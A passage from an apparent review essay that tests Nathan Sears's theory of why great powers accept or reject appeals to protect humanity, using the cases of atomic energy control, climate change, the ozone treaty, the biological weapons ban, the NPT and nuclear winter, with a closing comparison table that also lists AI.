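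Inspection was a problem whatever the leaders believed. The United States could not trust an agreement unless inspectors were free to look for secret plants, but their inspections would also reveal to American bombers where the Soviet plants were. In the earlier inequality, inspection makes it easier to hold back because the rival is less likely to cheat. But it also exposed the Soviet Union to a new danger, which could cancel that benefit.

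The Soviet fear of attack had some basis. Several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. In a 1949 book, the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to bomb Soviet atomic facilities unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. The philosopher Bertrand Russell also called for threats of war as part of a plan for world peace, and one audience member recalled him arguing for an attack before the Soviet Union was armed, to prevent a far worse war later. These are early cases of co-optation, which means using arguments about a threat to humanity to justify measures against a rival.

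Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was overdetermined, meaning that any of several causes might have been enough by itself. They doubt that better policymaking would have saved the plan, and they warn that the episode is a single case. The episode is good evidence that rivalry can defeat an appeal to humanity, though it does little to show that rivalry was the decisive cause.

### Disbelief and lock-in

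*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* puts more weight on disbelief. When the bomb was new, some people doubted that it endangered humanity's future, while others doubted that it called for extraordinary measures. The article holds that Truman was only half persuaded by the humanity framing and that Stalin never accepted it. If so, the framing's failure cannot be explained simply by both leaders putting national security first.

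Zaidi and Dafoe give some support to this view. The US Army thought atomic bombs would help slow a Soviet advance but would not transform war. Officials who thought mainly in terms of national power did not see a nuclear arms race as especially dangerous, and most policymakers looked no more than about a decade ahead. Their estimate of the danger on the right-hand side of the inequality was therefore low even before they took the Soviet Union into account.

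This amends Sears's account, though less than it first appears to, since he already counted leaders' beliefs about threats among his variables. It changes the remedy. The two governments needed inspections and reasons to trust each other if the problem was rivalry, but better and earlier evidence of the danger if it was disbelief. In 1946 they probably needed both, because Truman was losing faith in Soviet cooperation and Stalin showed no sign of thinking the bomb was a danger he shared with the Americans.

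The timing matters because the article uses the Collingridge dilemma. At the end of 1946, the United States would have had to give up about 7 bombs and a handful of plants. The American and Soviet stockpiles together passed 100 bombs in 1949 and 10,000 by 1959. The armed services had also come to depend on the weapon. In 1949, American admirals told Congress that the Air Force's plan for an atomic "blitz" on the Soviet Union was ineffective and immoral, but they wanted money instead for aircraft carriers that could launch their own atomic strikes. Britain, France and China had all tested bombs by 1964, before countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty to try to stop the spread.

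The dilemma fits the growth of the arsenals better than it fits what people knew in 1946. Many Americans already expected atomic bombs to destroy cities in the next major war. Scientists had predicted the arms race, and they had estimated more accurately than Groves when the Soviet Union would get the bomb. But the two leaders who could act on this knowledge were not persuaded by it.

Once the weapons were in place, another kind of neglect helped keep them there. Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, compares nuclear war with asteroid strikes and hundred-year floods, which are unlikely in any one year but very likely to happen eventually if nobody does anything. If the chance of nuclear war were 0.5% a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the risk would be about 2% over a four-year presidential term, 39% over a century and 92% over five centuries.

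In *Nuclear weapons and intergenerational exploitation*, Rendall argues that even if nuclear deterrence works as well as its defenders say, it exploits the people who will have to live through its eventual failure. He compares the way it shifts risk to later generations with big cars and cheap flights. The 2026 article adds that deterrence shifts risk to other countries and other species, and suggests that the same pattern might apply to climate engineering and possibly to AI.

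The neglect of rare catastrophes is a weak explanation for the failure of international control in 1946, because Hiroshima was recent and atomic war did not seem remote. It better explains why the weapons outlasted the rivalry that produced them. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States and Russia made large cuts, but each kept thousands of warheads. If fear of the rival had been the only obstacle to disarmament, they should have cut much further when that fear was lowest.

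## Climate change and the ozone layer: a failure and a success

In June 1988, more than 300 scientists, ministers and officials from 46 countries met in Toronto to discuss how people were changing the atmosphere. Their closing statement, in the United Nations' *The Changing Atmosphere* (1988), described an uncontrolled experiment whose consequences "could be second only to a global nuclear war". The participants asked governments to stop nearly all emissions of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals destroying the ozone layer, by 2000, and to cut carbon dioxide emissions to about 20% below their 1988 level by 2005.

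Within two years, governments agreed to phase out CFCs, and the industrialized countries later did so. But carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about a third between 1988 and 2005. The same people had made both requests in the same document, to the same governments, during the Cold War. The comparison isn't perfect, because countries had agreed on a first CFC treaty in 1987. Still, neither how well the scientists presented the danger nor how much the great powers distrusted each other easily explains the difference.

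### From Toronto to the "climate emergency"

Allan (2017), in *Second Only to Nuclear War*, treats the Toronto statement as a securitizing move with humanity as its referent object. The scientists had little new evidence. Since 1979 their models had predicted that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. They added the comparison with nuclear war, which drew on an earlier debate about nuclear winter, the cold and darkness that smoke from burning cities might cause. That September the Pugwash Council (1988), which leads an international movement of scientists against nuclear war, also urged its colleagues to extend their concern to global environmental destruction.

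Governments listened. In a speech the same month, the British prime minister Margaret Thatcher spoke of an "experiment" with the atmosphere. In December the UN General Assembly endorsed the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the science. In 1992 governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the treaty under which they still negotiate. Allan concludes that the alarm produced institutions but no emergency measures.

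Some supporters of the panel even hoped it would restrain the scientists. Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, recalls that officials in the Reagan administration who usually opposed environmental policies liked the idea because it promised governments more control over the science. (Richard Benedick was the chief American negotiator on ozone, and he had recommended such a panel for the opposite reason, to make the findings more credible.)

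Extraordinary measures against climate change might include a worldwide ban on new coal mines, sanctions on large emitters, or an international body that could enforce targets. Governments have adopted none of these. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it.

Declarations have been much easier to get. In 2019 the British House of Commons, the Canadian House of Commons and the European Parliament each declared a climate emergency. The day after the Canadian vote, Canada's government approved expanding a pipeline that carries oil from Alberta to the Pacific coast. Britain did more, setting a legal target within two months of net zero emissions by 2050. That was a serious commitment, but it was an ordinary law with a deadline thirty years away. All three declarations pass only the looser of the two tests of audience acceptance.

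Voters often make the same distinction. In Pew Research Center surveys, most Americans call climate change a major threat but rank it low among the issues they want the government to deal with. Americans answered Cold War surveys about nuclear war in much the same way.

### Climate as a cause of conflict

Defence ministries and armed forces framed climate change differently. They called it a "threat multiplier", meaning that drought, hunger and displacement make armed conflict more likely in places that are already unstable. In this framing, the threat is the wars and migration that a warmer climate may cause, and the aim is to protect the stability of states and the armed forces' ability to operate.

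The change of referent object also changed the policies that seemed to follow. A defence ministry that worries about conflict and migration can plan for more disaster relief, buy equipment that works in extreme heat, and protect its bases from floods. These precautions are sensible but do almost nothing to reduce emissions. When European governments announced emissions targets in the early 2000s, they rarely justified them on security grounds.

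The new framing also rested on weaker evidence. Scientists are far surer that burning fossil fuels warms the planet than that this warming helped cause any particular war, and researchers still dispute whether it contributed to the wars in Darfur and Syria. Once advocates based their case on conflict, opponents in the UN Security Council could attack that disputed link.

The Council first debated the subject in 2007. In 2011, according to The Wire, an Indian news site, it issued a statement of concern that climate change might "in the long run" aggravate existing threats to peace. The Planetary Security Initiative (2021) notes that the Council also passed resolutions mentioning the effects of warming in particular places, including Iraq and several African countries. In 2020 Germany circulated a draft of what would have been the first resolution on climate and security in general, but dropped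 it after hostile responses from China, Russia and the United States.

A year later the United States had a new president and supported a similar draft, though its rivalry with China had not eased. The change in the American position therefore fits the other variables in Sears's theory, domestic politics and leaders' beliefs, better than it fits a change in the distribution of power.

### The veto of December 2021

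Ireland and Niger put that draft to a vote on 13 December 2021. It had 113 co-sponsors, according to Security Council Report's *S/2021/990* (2021). As Third World Network describes it, the draft asked the UN secretary-general to report within two years on how climate change affected security in countries already on the Council's agenda, and to make climate risk a central part of conflict prevention. It contained no emissions cuts. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, considered its main purpose symbolic.

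Twelve members voted in favour, India and Russia voted against, and China abstained. Russia's vote was a veto, so the draft failed. The three governments gave their reasons in speeches, which the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk into Conflict-Prevention* summarizes:

- Russia argued that the draft diverted attention from the real causes of conflict and that climate change belonged in the negotiations under the Framework Convention. Its ambassador also accused Western countries of imposing their approach, and warned that the resolution would give the Council a pretext to intervene in any country's internal affairs.
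- India said that the Council neither worked by consensus nor reflected the interests of developing countries. It accused the draft's supporters of trying to hide their lack of progress elsewhere, and said developed countries should provide $1 trillion in climate finance.
- China called the link between climate and conflict complex and spoke of the need to avoid the "securitization" of climate issues. It complained that the draft did not address emissions cuts and could give developed countries new excuses to avoid their historical responsibilities.

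These speeches show plenty of distrust of the West, but none of the three governments denied that climate change was a serious problem or suggested that cutting emissions would help a military rival. They objected mainly to the forum and to who would pay. They may have had other, unstated reasons, but some of their objections had support among countries that voted yes. Kenya's ambassador recalled that at the Glasgow climate conference a month earlier, developed countries had backed away from some commitments with the help of some of the resolution's strongest supporters, and he asked what had changed for those supporters since.

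Two other facts suggest that the opposition was not total. The same month, Russia accepted a decision on climate cooperation in the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, as NUPI's *Russia’s ‘nyet’ does not mean climate security is off the Security Council* points out. Crisis Group reports that other Council members had warned China that a no vote could damage its image as a leader in climate diplomacy.

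The veto is therefore weak evidence that rivalry defeated an appeal to humanity. The draft was about conflict in unstable countries and made no such appeal, and passing it would have changed emissions little.

### A hole in the ozone layer

The ozone treaty began with the work of two chemists who were not looking for a threat to humanity. CFCs were cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable, and manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean computer chips. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that the stability that made CFCs useful also made them dangerous. CFCs last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. With less ozone, more people would get skin cancer, and crops and sea life would suffer.

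For a decade this remained a theory. In 1985, British scientists reported that spring ozone over their station in Antarctica was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. They had hesitated to publish because the result seemed too implausible. American and Japanese satellites had missed the loss because engineers had programmed the computers to reject readings so far below the models' predictions. Chlorine over Antarctica had tripled without any visible effect on ozone before it crossed an unexpected threshold.

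The British government opposed strict controls on CFCs and stopped funding the Antarctic research. According to Benedick, American chemical companies paid for it instead, because they wanted to settle the question one way or the other.

Negotiators agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required industrialized countries to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by 1999, and gave developing countries ten more years. The United States had asked for a 95% cut. One campaigner quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer* said the exemptions meant the real reduction would be only about 35%. The 1987 treaty might well have counted as a failure under Sears's definition.

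The protocol became a success because governments kept strengthening it. In 1990 they replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out, and they gradually extended the controls from 8 chemicals to more than 90. Every country eventually ratified the protocol. The ozone layer is slowly recovering. According to projections cited by ADST, an American archive of diplomats' oral histories, it will return to its 1980 level between 2050 and 2070.

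### Why Washington and Moscow both signed

The Soviet Union did not sign the treaty at Montreal. Time reported that the Soviet delegates said Moscow had to study the text first, though their leader predicted it would approve. The Soviet Union joined before the treaty took effect in 1989.

**The hardest bargaining was between the Americans and their European allies, not between the two superpowers.** Benedick lists the Soviet Union, Japan and the European Community among the governments that resisted controls. Robert Reinstein, another American negotiator, told ADST that the European position partly protected Imperial Chemical Industries, a British company that did not yet have substitutes for CFCs. Benedick's team once found an official European negotiating instruction on the letterhead of a French chemical company.

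The Soviet delegates, in Reinstein's account, were "pretty quiet". They were mainly concerned about halons, related chemicals that put out fires in aircraft cockpits, which the American armed forces also needed. The 1987 treaty capped halons without requiring cuts and let the Soviet Union finish CFC plants already under construction. The United States gave up little by making these concessions, and neither side could expect to gain a decisive advantage in the Cold War by making more refrigerants.

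**Few producers had to change.** The United States and the European Community made about three-quarters of the world's CFCs, and one American company, DuPont, made nearly a quarter. An agreement among a handful of governments and firms could therefore cover most production. Carbon dioxide, by contrast, comes from almost every power station, car and factory on earth.

**Substitutes were in sight in 1987, though not ready.** DuPont expected to need another five to seven years, thought the alternatives would cost two to five times as much, and still denied any imminent hazard. But American industry had accepted the principle of international controls a year earlier, and the treaty meant companies could expect a market for whatever they invented. An industry group estimated that a freeze would cost the United States about $1 billion by 2000, a tiny amount for an economy of that size. By contrast,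 replacing fossil fuels would have meant rebuilding the energy supply of every industrial country.

**Countries had little to gain by staying out.** The treaty banned trade in CFCs with countries that refused to join, and threatened to restrict trade in products that contained them. Reinstein had South Korea in mind, where a manufacturer could otherwise have kept using the cheaper chemicals and undersold American refrigerators. In the earlier inequality, the trade rules made *F*, the loss from falling behind, much smaller. Almost every country joined, and the parties never had to impose the restrictions.

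**The harm was visible**, though how much this mattered in 1987 is disputed. "The hole changed everything," Rowland told the *Los Angeles Times*, because it made governments believe there was a problem. But Benedick recalls that during the negotiations most scientists still regarded the hole as an anomaly, and no one had measured a meaningful loss of ozone over the places where most people live. Proof that CFCs were to blame came only after the treaty. Both accounts can be right, since the hole could alarm governments before scientists knew what caused it. The later evidence probably did more for the 1990 phase-out than for the original treaty.

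Benedick also credits his delegation's restraint in not exaggerating the danger. He thinks that alarmism about the climate after the hot summer of 1988 provoked a backlash and then apathy. Tone may have mattered, but the low cost of replacing CFCs seems a better explanation. The Toronto participants included ozone depletion in their comparison with nuclear war, and governments still tightened the ozone treaty two years later.

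### Climate policy without a Cold War

The ozone treaty shows that Cold War rivals could agree to protect everyone, but it is not a hard test of Sears's theory, because relations were already improving in 1987 and CFCs had little military value. Climate change is harder to explain with his theory, because policy also stalled when the great powers had least to fear from each other.

In the 1990s the Soviet Union was gone and China was still far weaker than the United States. If rivalry had been the main obstacle to a strong climate agreement, this was the time to reach one. But in 1997, while the Kyoto Protocol was being negotiated, the US Senate resolved by 95 votes to 0 that the country should not sign any climate treaty that set no limits for developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. President George W. Bush abandoned the protocol in 2001. Terrorism became the new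 security threat that year. The US National Security Strategy of 2002 barely mentioned climate change, and the British and Australian defence papers of 2003 left it out.

Tension between the great powers later returned, but it made no clear difference to climate agreements. Governments reached the Paris Agreement the year after Russia annexed Crimea, and it was weak in much the same way as the agreements of calmer years.

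The senators were thinking about China and India as competitors for factories and jobs. A defender of Sears could call this rivalry, but a country can worry about its factories without seeing anyone as an enemy. Rabitz's collective action problem explains this better, because each country gains from cheap fossil fuels while everyone shares the damage, whether or not any great power is hostile. Uchaev and Kvartalnov's explanation, that states struggle to think of humanity's time as limited, doesn't require a hostile great power either.

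## Biological weapons and nuclear proliferation: agreements between rivals

Between 1968 and 1972, while Americans were fighting a Soviet-supplied army in Vietnam, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to three treaties limiting weapons that could kill millions of people. These treaties are a harder test of Sears's theory than the ozone agreement, because weapons matter much more to armed forces than the refrigerants which that agreement restricted.

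Sears lists nuclear proliferation and biological weapons among the dangers that the great powers agreed were existential. The wording of the treaties supports him. The preamble to the Non-Proliferation Treaty refers to the devastation that a nuclear war would bring upon all mankind, and the Biological Weapons Convention aims to rule out biological weapons "for the sake of all mankind". But Baruch and Gromyko also appealed to the interests of mankind in 1946 and failed to agree, so such language alone cannot explain why their successors succeeded.

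### Why Nixon gave up germ weapons

An official at the United Kingdom Mission to the United Nations (1967) told someone who had drafted a proposed treaty on germ warfare that disarmament ought to be easier in this field. But the official feared that the Soviet Union would never accept the necessary inspections, and imagined that the United States would not accept a treaty without them. Within five years, both countries had signed a treaty that did not provide for inspections.

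The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. But many countries reserved the right to retaliate with them, so according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the protocol was in practice only a promise not to use them first. Later talks covered both kinds of weapon together and made no progress. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first, and the next year it presented a draft treaty that would ban countries from having them.

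Fred Mulley, the British minister responsible, acknowledged to the House of Commons that no advance inspection could guarantee that nobody was making the weapons illicitly (Hansard, 1969). A factory that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for bombs. The draft therefore relied on investigating complaints after the event.

Richard Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, had asked for a review of American policy in April 1969. He expected growing criticism of the American programmes, which the Vietnam War had made more controversial. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, gave his former colleague Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, studies arguing that biological weapons were very risky and of little use. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) collects the declassified papers, which give an unusually full picture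 of the reasoning.

The staff of the National Security Council reached much the same conclusion in a secret summary that October. They wrote that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". Nobody could confine the weapons' effects or predict them reliably. Retaliating with them would come too late to matter, because infection takes time, and in an all-out nuclear war they would probably be redundant. The staff knew of no country that considered such weapons important to its security.

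They also noted that the weapons were cheap and almost any industrial country could make them. This gave a country with thousands of nuclear warheads a selfish reason to want a ban, since cheap weapons of mass destruction most help states that can't afford expensive ones.

Every agency favoured keeping only defensive research, except the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services. Nixon agreed with the majority, and on 25 November 1969 he announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and support the aims of the British draft. He said that mankind already held "too many of the seeds of its own destruction". Wampler reports that the next day Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson, the previous president, could not have achieved this.

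Nixon publicly presented biological weapons as a threat to humanity, while his staff's case against them was mostly about their military value and the political damage of keeping them. That damage came partly from the many people who found the weapons abhorrent, so moral appeals could affect the decision even if they didn't persuade the president.

The treatment of chemical weapons is further evidence. The United States had about 30,000 tons of them, and the same review covered both chemical and biological weapons. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, which recorded Nixon's decisions, gave the purpose of the chemical programme as deterring other countries from using such weapons and retaliating if they did. Officials saw a use for nerve gas on a European battlefield and kept it. Governments did not agree on a worldwide ban on chemical weapons until after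 the Cold War.

A defender of Sears could answer that disease is a greater threat to humanity than nerve gas because it can spread. This is true, and it makes the case hard to interpret, because the lack of control that makes a germ weapon dangerous to everyone also makes it unattractive to a general. The staff summary describes this lack of control as a military defect and does not mention the survival of humanity.

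Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, attributes the lack of inspections to the weapons' low value. Powerful countries that think they have better weapons lose little when a rival cheats, so they have less need to detect cheating. In the earlier inequality, *F* (the loss from falling behind) was close to zero for the United States, so it could accept a high chance of Soviet defection.

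### A treaty and a secret programme

The Soviet Union at first insisted on a single treaty for chemical and biological weapons. Lord Brockway, a British peer, linked its reluctance to China's absence from the talks, according to Hansard. On 30 March 1971, the Soviet Union presented its own draft, covering only biological weapons and toxins. Michael Guhin of the National Security Council staff told Kissinger in a memorandum the same day that this was a substantial move towards the American position. He wrote that Moscow was apparently counting on the United States to ratify the Geneva Protocol soon.

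The final text came directly from the Soviet draft, as a British minister acknowledged in Parliament (Hansard, 1971). It left out a British provision for the UN secretary-general to investigate automatically if a country said it had been attacked with germ weapons. Milton Leitenberg, a historian of biological weapons, told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) that the American and Soviet negotiators also dropped a ban on research. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States and the Soviet Union each had a veto.

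The two countries signed the convention on 10 April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. But according to Leitenberg, the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee had approved a massive expansion of the country's offensive programme at the end of 1971.

Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, tries to explain why Moscow did the opposite of Washington, and attributes much of the decision to two men. One was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with access to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev. He feared that Soviet biology was falling far behind the West's and saw that military money could rescue it. Former weapons scientists credit him with saying that the Central Committee would not fund ten medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas allows that the remark may be apocryphal. The other was General Yefim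 Smirnov, who ran the existing germ warfare programme and wanted to keep it.

Some Soviet defence officials thought, as the Americans had concluded, that nuclear weapons made biological ones unnecessary, but they lost the argument. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov probably told doubters that the United States had moved its programme into universities and private companies rather than ending it. In 1970 an American army journal published an article about weapons that might harm only certain ethnic groups. In the Soviet Union such an article would have signalled official approval, and Soviet officers may have assumed that the American one did too.

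The United States had destroyed its biological weapons stocks in front of American and foreign reporters. In August 1972 it let a Soviet delegation visit former germ warfare laboratories being converted to cancer research, but the delegation's leader complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told scientists in the Soviet programme that the Americans were still developing biological weapons. According to *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012), a report on Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history, Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed that the United States was making one.

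There was a grain of truth in the suspicion. Congressional hearings in 1975 revealed that the CIA had kept a small stock of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, in violation of Nixon's order. This came too late to explain the decision of 1971, but it can only have strengthened Soviet distrust. **Even open, one-sided disarmament did not convince the rival that it was safe.**

The programme that followed was the largest of its kind in history. An ostensibly civilian organization called Biopreparat used genetic engineering to try to make bacteria and viruses more useful as weapons. One line of research targeted people and another targeted crops and livestock. Estimates of the total workforce run to tens of thousands. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme existed and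 ordered an end to it, but Russian officials have since resumed denying it.

No available document shows why Brezhnev signed the treaty. The Soviet files on the weapons programme are still secret, and the scientists who later talked lacked the clearance to know what the leadership discussed. Zilinskas quotes Brezhnev as reportedly telling a 1971 Politburo meeting that communists had to "string along with the capitalists for a while" to get credit and technology from them, while military programmes continued. If the quotation is accurate, the treaty was part of a temporary improvement in relations. Brezhnev may also have paid little attention to it, since he left most military decisions to the defence ministry. Neither possibility suggests that concern for humanity persuaded him.

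Trager thinks the convention still probably reduced the role of biological weapons in world affairs a great deal, though nobody can be sure what would have happened without it. He points out that scientists could no longer admit to working on these weapons, and that in recent years only Syria has claimed to have them.

Countries later tried to add inspections, but the talks stopped in August 2001 (The Trench, 2022). The United States had rejected the proposed text the month before. According to Wampler, it doubted that inspectors could detect cheating and worried that inspections would expose defensive research and companies' secrets. Great-power rivalry does not explain this refusal well, because Russia was weak and its relations with the United States were fairly good.

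### The bargain over nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required much less of the superpowers than the biological ban did. It recognized the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 as nuclear powers. These countries (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons but promised not to help anyone else get them. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let international inspectors check their civilian nuclear plants.

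The Soviet Union, which Germany had invaded less than thirty years earlier, wanted above all to keep West Germany from getting the bomb. The talks stalled for years over an American plan for a NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles under joint control, which Moscow saw as a first step towards a German bomb. The talks moved forward after Washington dropped the plan.

The United States worried about nuclear weapons in the hands of its allies as well as its enemies. An ally with a few bombs might start a war that drew America in, or stop listening to American advice. After China's first nuclear test in October 1964, President Johnson appointed a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary. In a secret report of January 1965, since declassified, the committee advised him that preventing the further spread of nuclear weapons was clearly in the national interest. It warned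 that American influence would decline as more countries got the bomb, and that even friendly countries' weapons could eventually threaten the United States.

The American government supported the treaty largely for national security reasons. The Soviet government's reasons seem to have been similar, though historians have fewer of its internal records. The two adversaries both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb, and both could gain from the treaty without trusting each other very much. Inspection was also easier to agree on than in 1946, because it applied to countries without the bomb and not to Soviet or American weapons plants.

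In return, the other countries received two main promises. The treaty gave them a right to peaceful nuclear technology, with help from more advanced countries. The nuclear powers also promised to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and eventually disarming, but set no deadline. Trager adds that security guarantees helped reassure countries that gave up the option of a bomb. West Germany and Japan, for instance, had American protection.

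India refused to join a treaty it considered discriminatory, and it tested a nuclear device in 1974. Some scholars also argue that sharing civilian technology helped some countries develop weapons they would not otherwise have built.

The disarmament promise is the best test of whether concern for all humanity motivated the treaty. The American and Soviet arsenals were the ones that could have destroyed civilization, and together they grew from roughly 39,000 warheads in 1968 to more than 60,000 in the mid-1980s. American and Soviet leaders may have sincerely feared for humanity and thought that a world with thirty nuclear powers would be even more dangerous, but they acted on this fear only where it required sacrifices from other countries.

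### Missile defence and nuclear winter

Belfield, in *Nathan Sears*, suggests another example of great-power consensus: the control of anti-ballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming missiles. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of May 1972 limited each superpower to two defended sites with 100 interceptors each. The argument for limits was that a side able to block retaliation might be tempted to strike first, and that the other side would build more missiles to get through. Belfield cites the political scientist Emanuel Adler, who in 1992 traced how American scientists and strategists developed such ideas and spread them to Soviet counterparts. There is some evidence that the Soviets were persuaded, since their premier, Alexei Kosygin, had rejected the argument when Johnson's government put it to him in 1967. But the defences were also expensive and of doubtful value. Minutes of the National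 Security Council (1969) record David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, saying there was "no simple rationale or basis for going ahead", and a U.S. State Department history says a tightening budget constrained Nixon's defence plans. The two governments came to agree that they could protect themselves by leaving each able to destroy the other. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

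Nuclear winter is probably the best candidate for a humanity framing that changed a leader's mind. In 1983, American scientists including Carl Sagan calculated that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests far from the war, and Soviet scientists reached similar results. If they were right, even a country that launched a successful first strike might starve. Mikhail Gorbachev, who signed a treaty with Ronald Reagan in 1987 to eliminate a whole class of nuclear missiles, said in 2000 that this research had been a great stimulus to act. His account deserves some weight, but he gave it long afterwards and had reason to stress his moral motives. He also badly needed to cut military spending. Other scientists soon predicted milder cooling. In a 1985 report to Congress, the Pentagon accepted that nuclear winter was possible but concluded that this strengthened the case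 for its existing policies, including research on missile defence.

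## What separates the successes from the failures

Sears examined ten appeals on behalf of humanity and counted four as successes and six as failures. According to *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he studied three of them in detail: atomic energy, biological weapons and AI. Belfield lists most of the verdicts in *Nathan Sears*. In the table, only the verdicts are Sears's. The other entries, and most of the dates, are rough judgements based on the record of each case.

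| Case | Great-power rivalry | Agreement on the threat | Cost of the remedy to the great powers | Substitutes | Checking compliance | Sears's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of atomic energy, 1942–46 | Rising | Weak | High | None | Hard, and exposes targets | Failure |
| Spread of nuclear weapons, 1960s | High | Strong | Low | Protection by an ally | Inspections, but only of states without the bomb | Success |
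| Biological weapons, 1968–72 | High, starting to ease | Strong in public | Low | Nuclear weapons | None | Success |
| Nuclear winter, from 1983 | High, then easing | Partial | High | None | Satellites, later inspections | Success |
| Ozone hole, 1985–90 | Easing | Strong by 1990 | Low | In sight | Fairly easy, with few producers | Success |
| Global warming, from 1988 | Low, later rising | Wide in words | High | Few at first | Fairly easy | Failure |
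| Biodiversity loss, from 1992 | Low, later rising | Wide in words | High | Few | Partial | Failure |
| Ban on nuclear weapons, 2010s | Rising | Split over the remedy | High | None | Hard for the last few warheads | Failure |
| AI, from 2014 | Rising | Disputed | High | None for the most capable systems | Untested | Failure |
| Climate emergency, from 2019 | High | Wide in words | High, but falling | Growing | Fairly easy | Failure |

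The campaign to ban nuclear weapons came closest to a pure appeal to humanity. *Nuclear Disarmament and the Security of Humanity* (Kurosawa, 2017) explains that governments had traditionally discussed disarmament as a way to improve military security, and that a humanitarian approach had emerged only in the previous few years. In July 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt a treaty banning the weapons. None of the nine nuclear-armed countries has joined, so the appeal mostly persuaded governments that had no nuclear weapons to give up.

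Of the failures, biodiversity has the least to do with military security, since nobody had suggested that protecting forests or fish would leave a country open to attack. Governments agreed on a convention to protect biodiversity in 1992 and in 2010 set twenty targets for the following decade, but by 2020 they had fully met none of them.

### How much rivalry explains

The successes came in tenser times than most of the failures, so hostility between the great powers does not by itself explain the difference. All four successes date from the Cold War, while five of the six failures took place mostly or entirely after it. The 1990s, when the great powers had least to fear from each other, produced weak agreements on both the climate and biodiversity.

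During the Cold War, two governments could settle most questions about weapons between them, which made negotiation easier. The rivalry also became fairly stable. By the late 1960s each superpower could destroy the other whatever the other did, so neither risked much by accepting a limit on something less important. The first of Sears's three variables, the stability of the distribution of power, fits this history better than the simple claim that rivals cannot cooperate. But the distribution of power was also stable in the 1990s, when no country came close to matching the United States, and the climate appeal still failed.

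The argument from rivalry is stronger when it is about whether giving up the particular technology could let a rival win than when it is about the general state of relations. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* presents a formal model of states racing to adopt a powerful military technology. Each state trades safety against performance in the race, and an accident harms everyone. In the model, races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly increases the chance of winning.

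The atomic bomb looked decisive to many people in 1946, but germ weapons did not look decisive to Nixon's advisers in 1969, and refrigerants offered no way to win a war. This narrower version of the argument fits the failures over atomic energy and the nuclear ban, and Sears would add AI. It doesn't explain the failures over global warming, the climate emergency and biodiversity, which make up half of the total.

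### Humanity's time and the state's time

Governments usually plan as if their countries will last forever. They borrow money for fifty years and sign treaties with no end date. Uchaev and Kvartalnov call this assumption indefinite temporality and argue that the system of sovereign states depends on it. A warning that humanity could go extinct contradicts this assumption.

*Katechontic Temporality and Political Form* (Uchaev, 2024) dates this newer sense of time to the second half of the twentieth century, when people became more aware of what nuclear war and climate change might do. Many older religious expectations of the end of the world promised salvation afterwards, but the new kind of ending would be entirely bad, so people have to prevent it.

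According to Uchaev and Kvartalnov, the contradiction has two effects. People who take the warning seriously end up challenging the system of states itself. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, for example, would have taken uranium mines away from nations. Leaders, whose authority comes from that system, tend instead to "eternalize" the danger, treating it as something humanity can live with indefinitely. Uchaev and Kvartalnov trace these effects in the 1940s debates on atomic energy and the climate talks of 1987 to 1992.

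Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2022) had already applied the idea to nuclear weapons. Their evidence includes the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan to shoot down incoming missiles, and the changing aims of the anti-nuclear movement. They conclude that a world of separate nuclear-armed states cannot last. Either people come to see humanity's time as limited and accept an authority above states, or they underestimate the danger and make nuclear war more likely.

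This explanation has an advantage over rivalry because it applies even when there is no enemy. It can explain why a parliament declares a climate emergency and then returns to ordinary business. It also fits the nuclear powers' promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Because the promise had no deadline, they could accept the goal and keep planning for a future with nuclear weapons.

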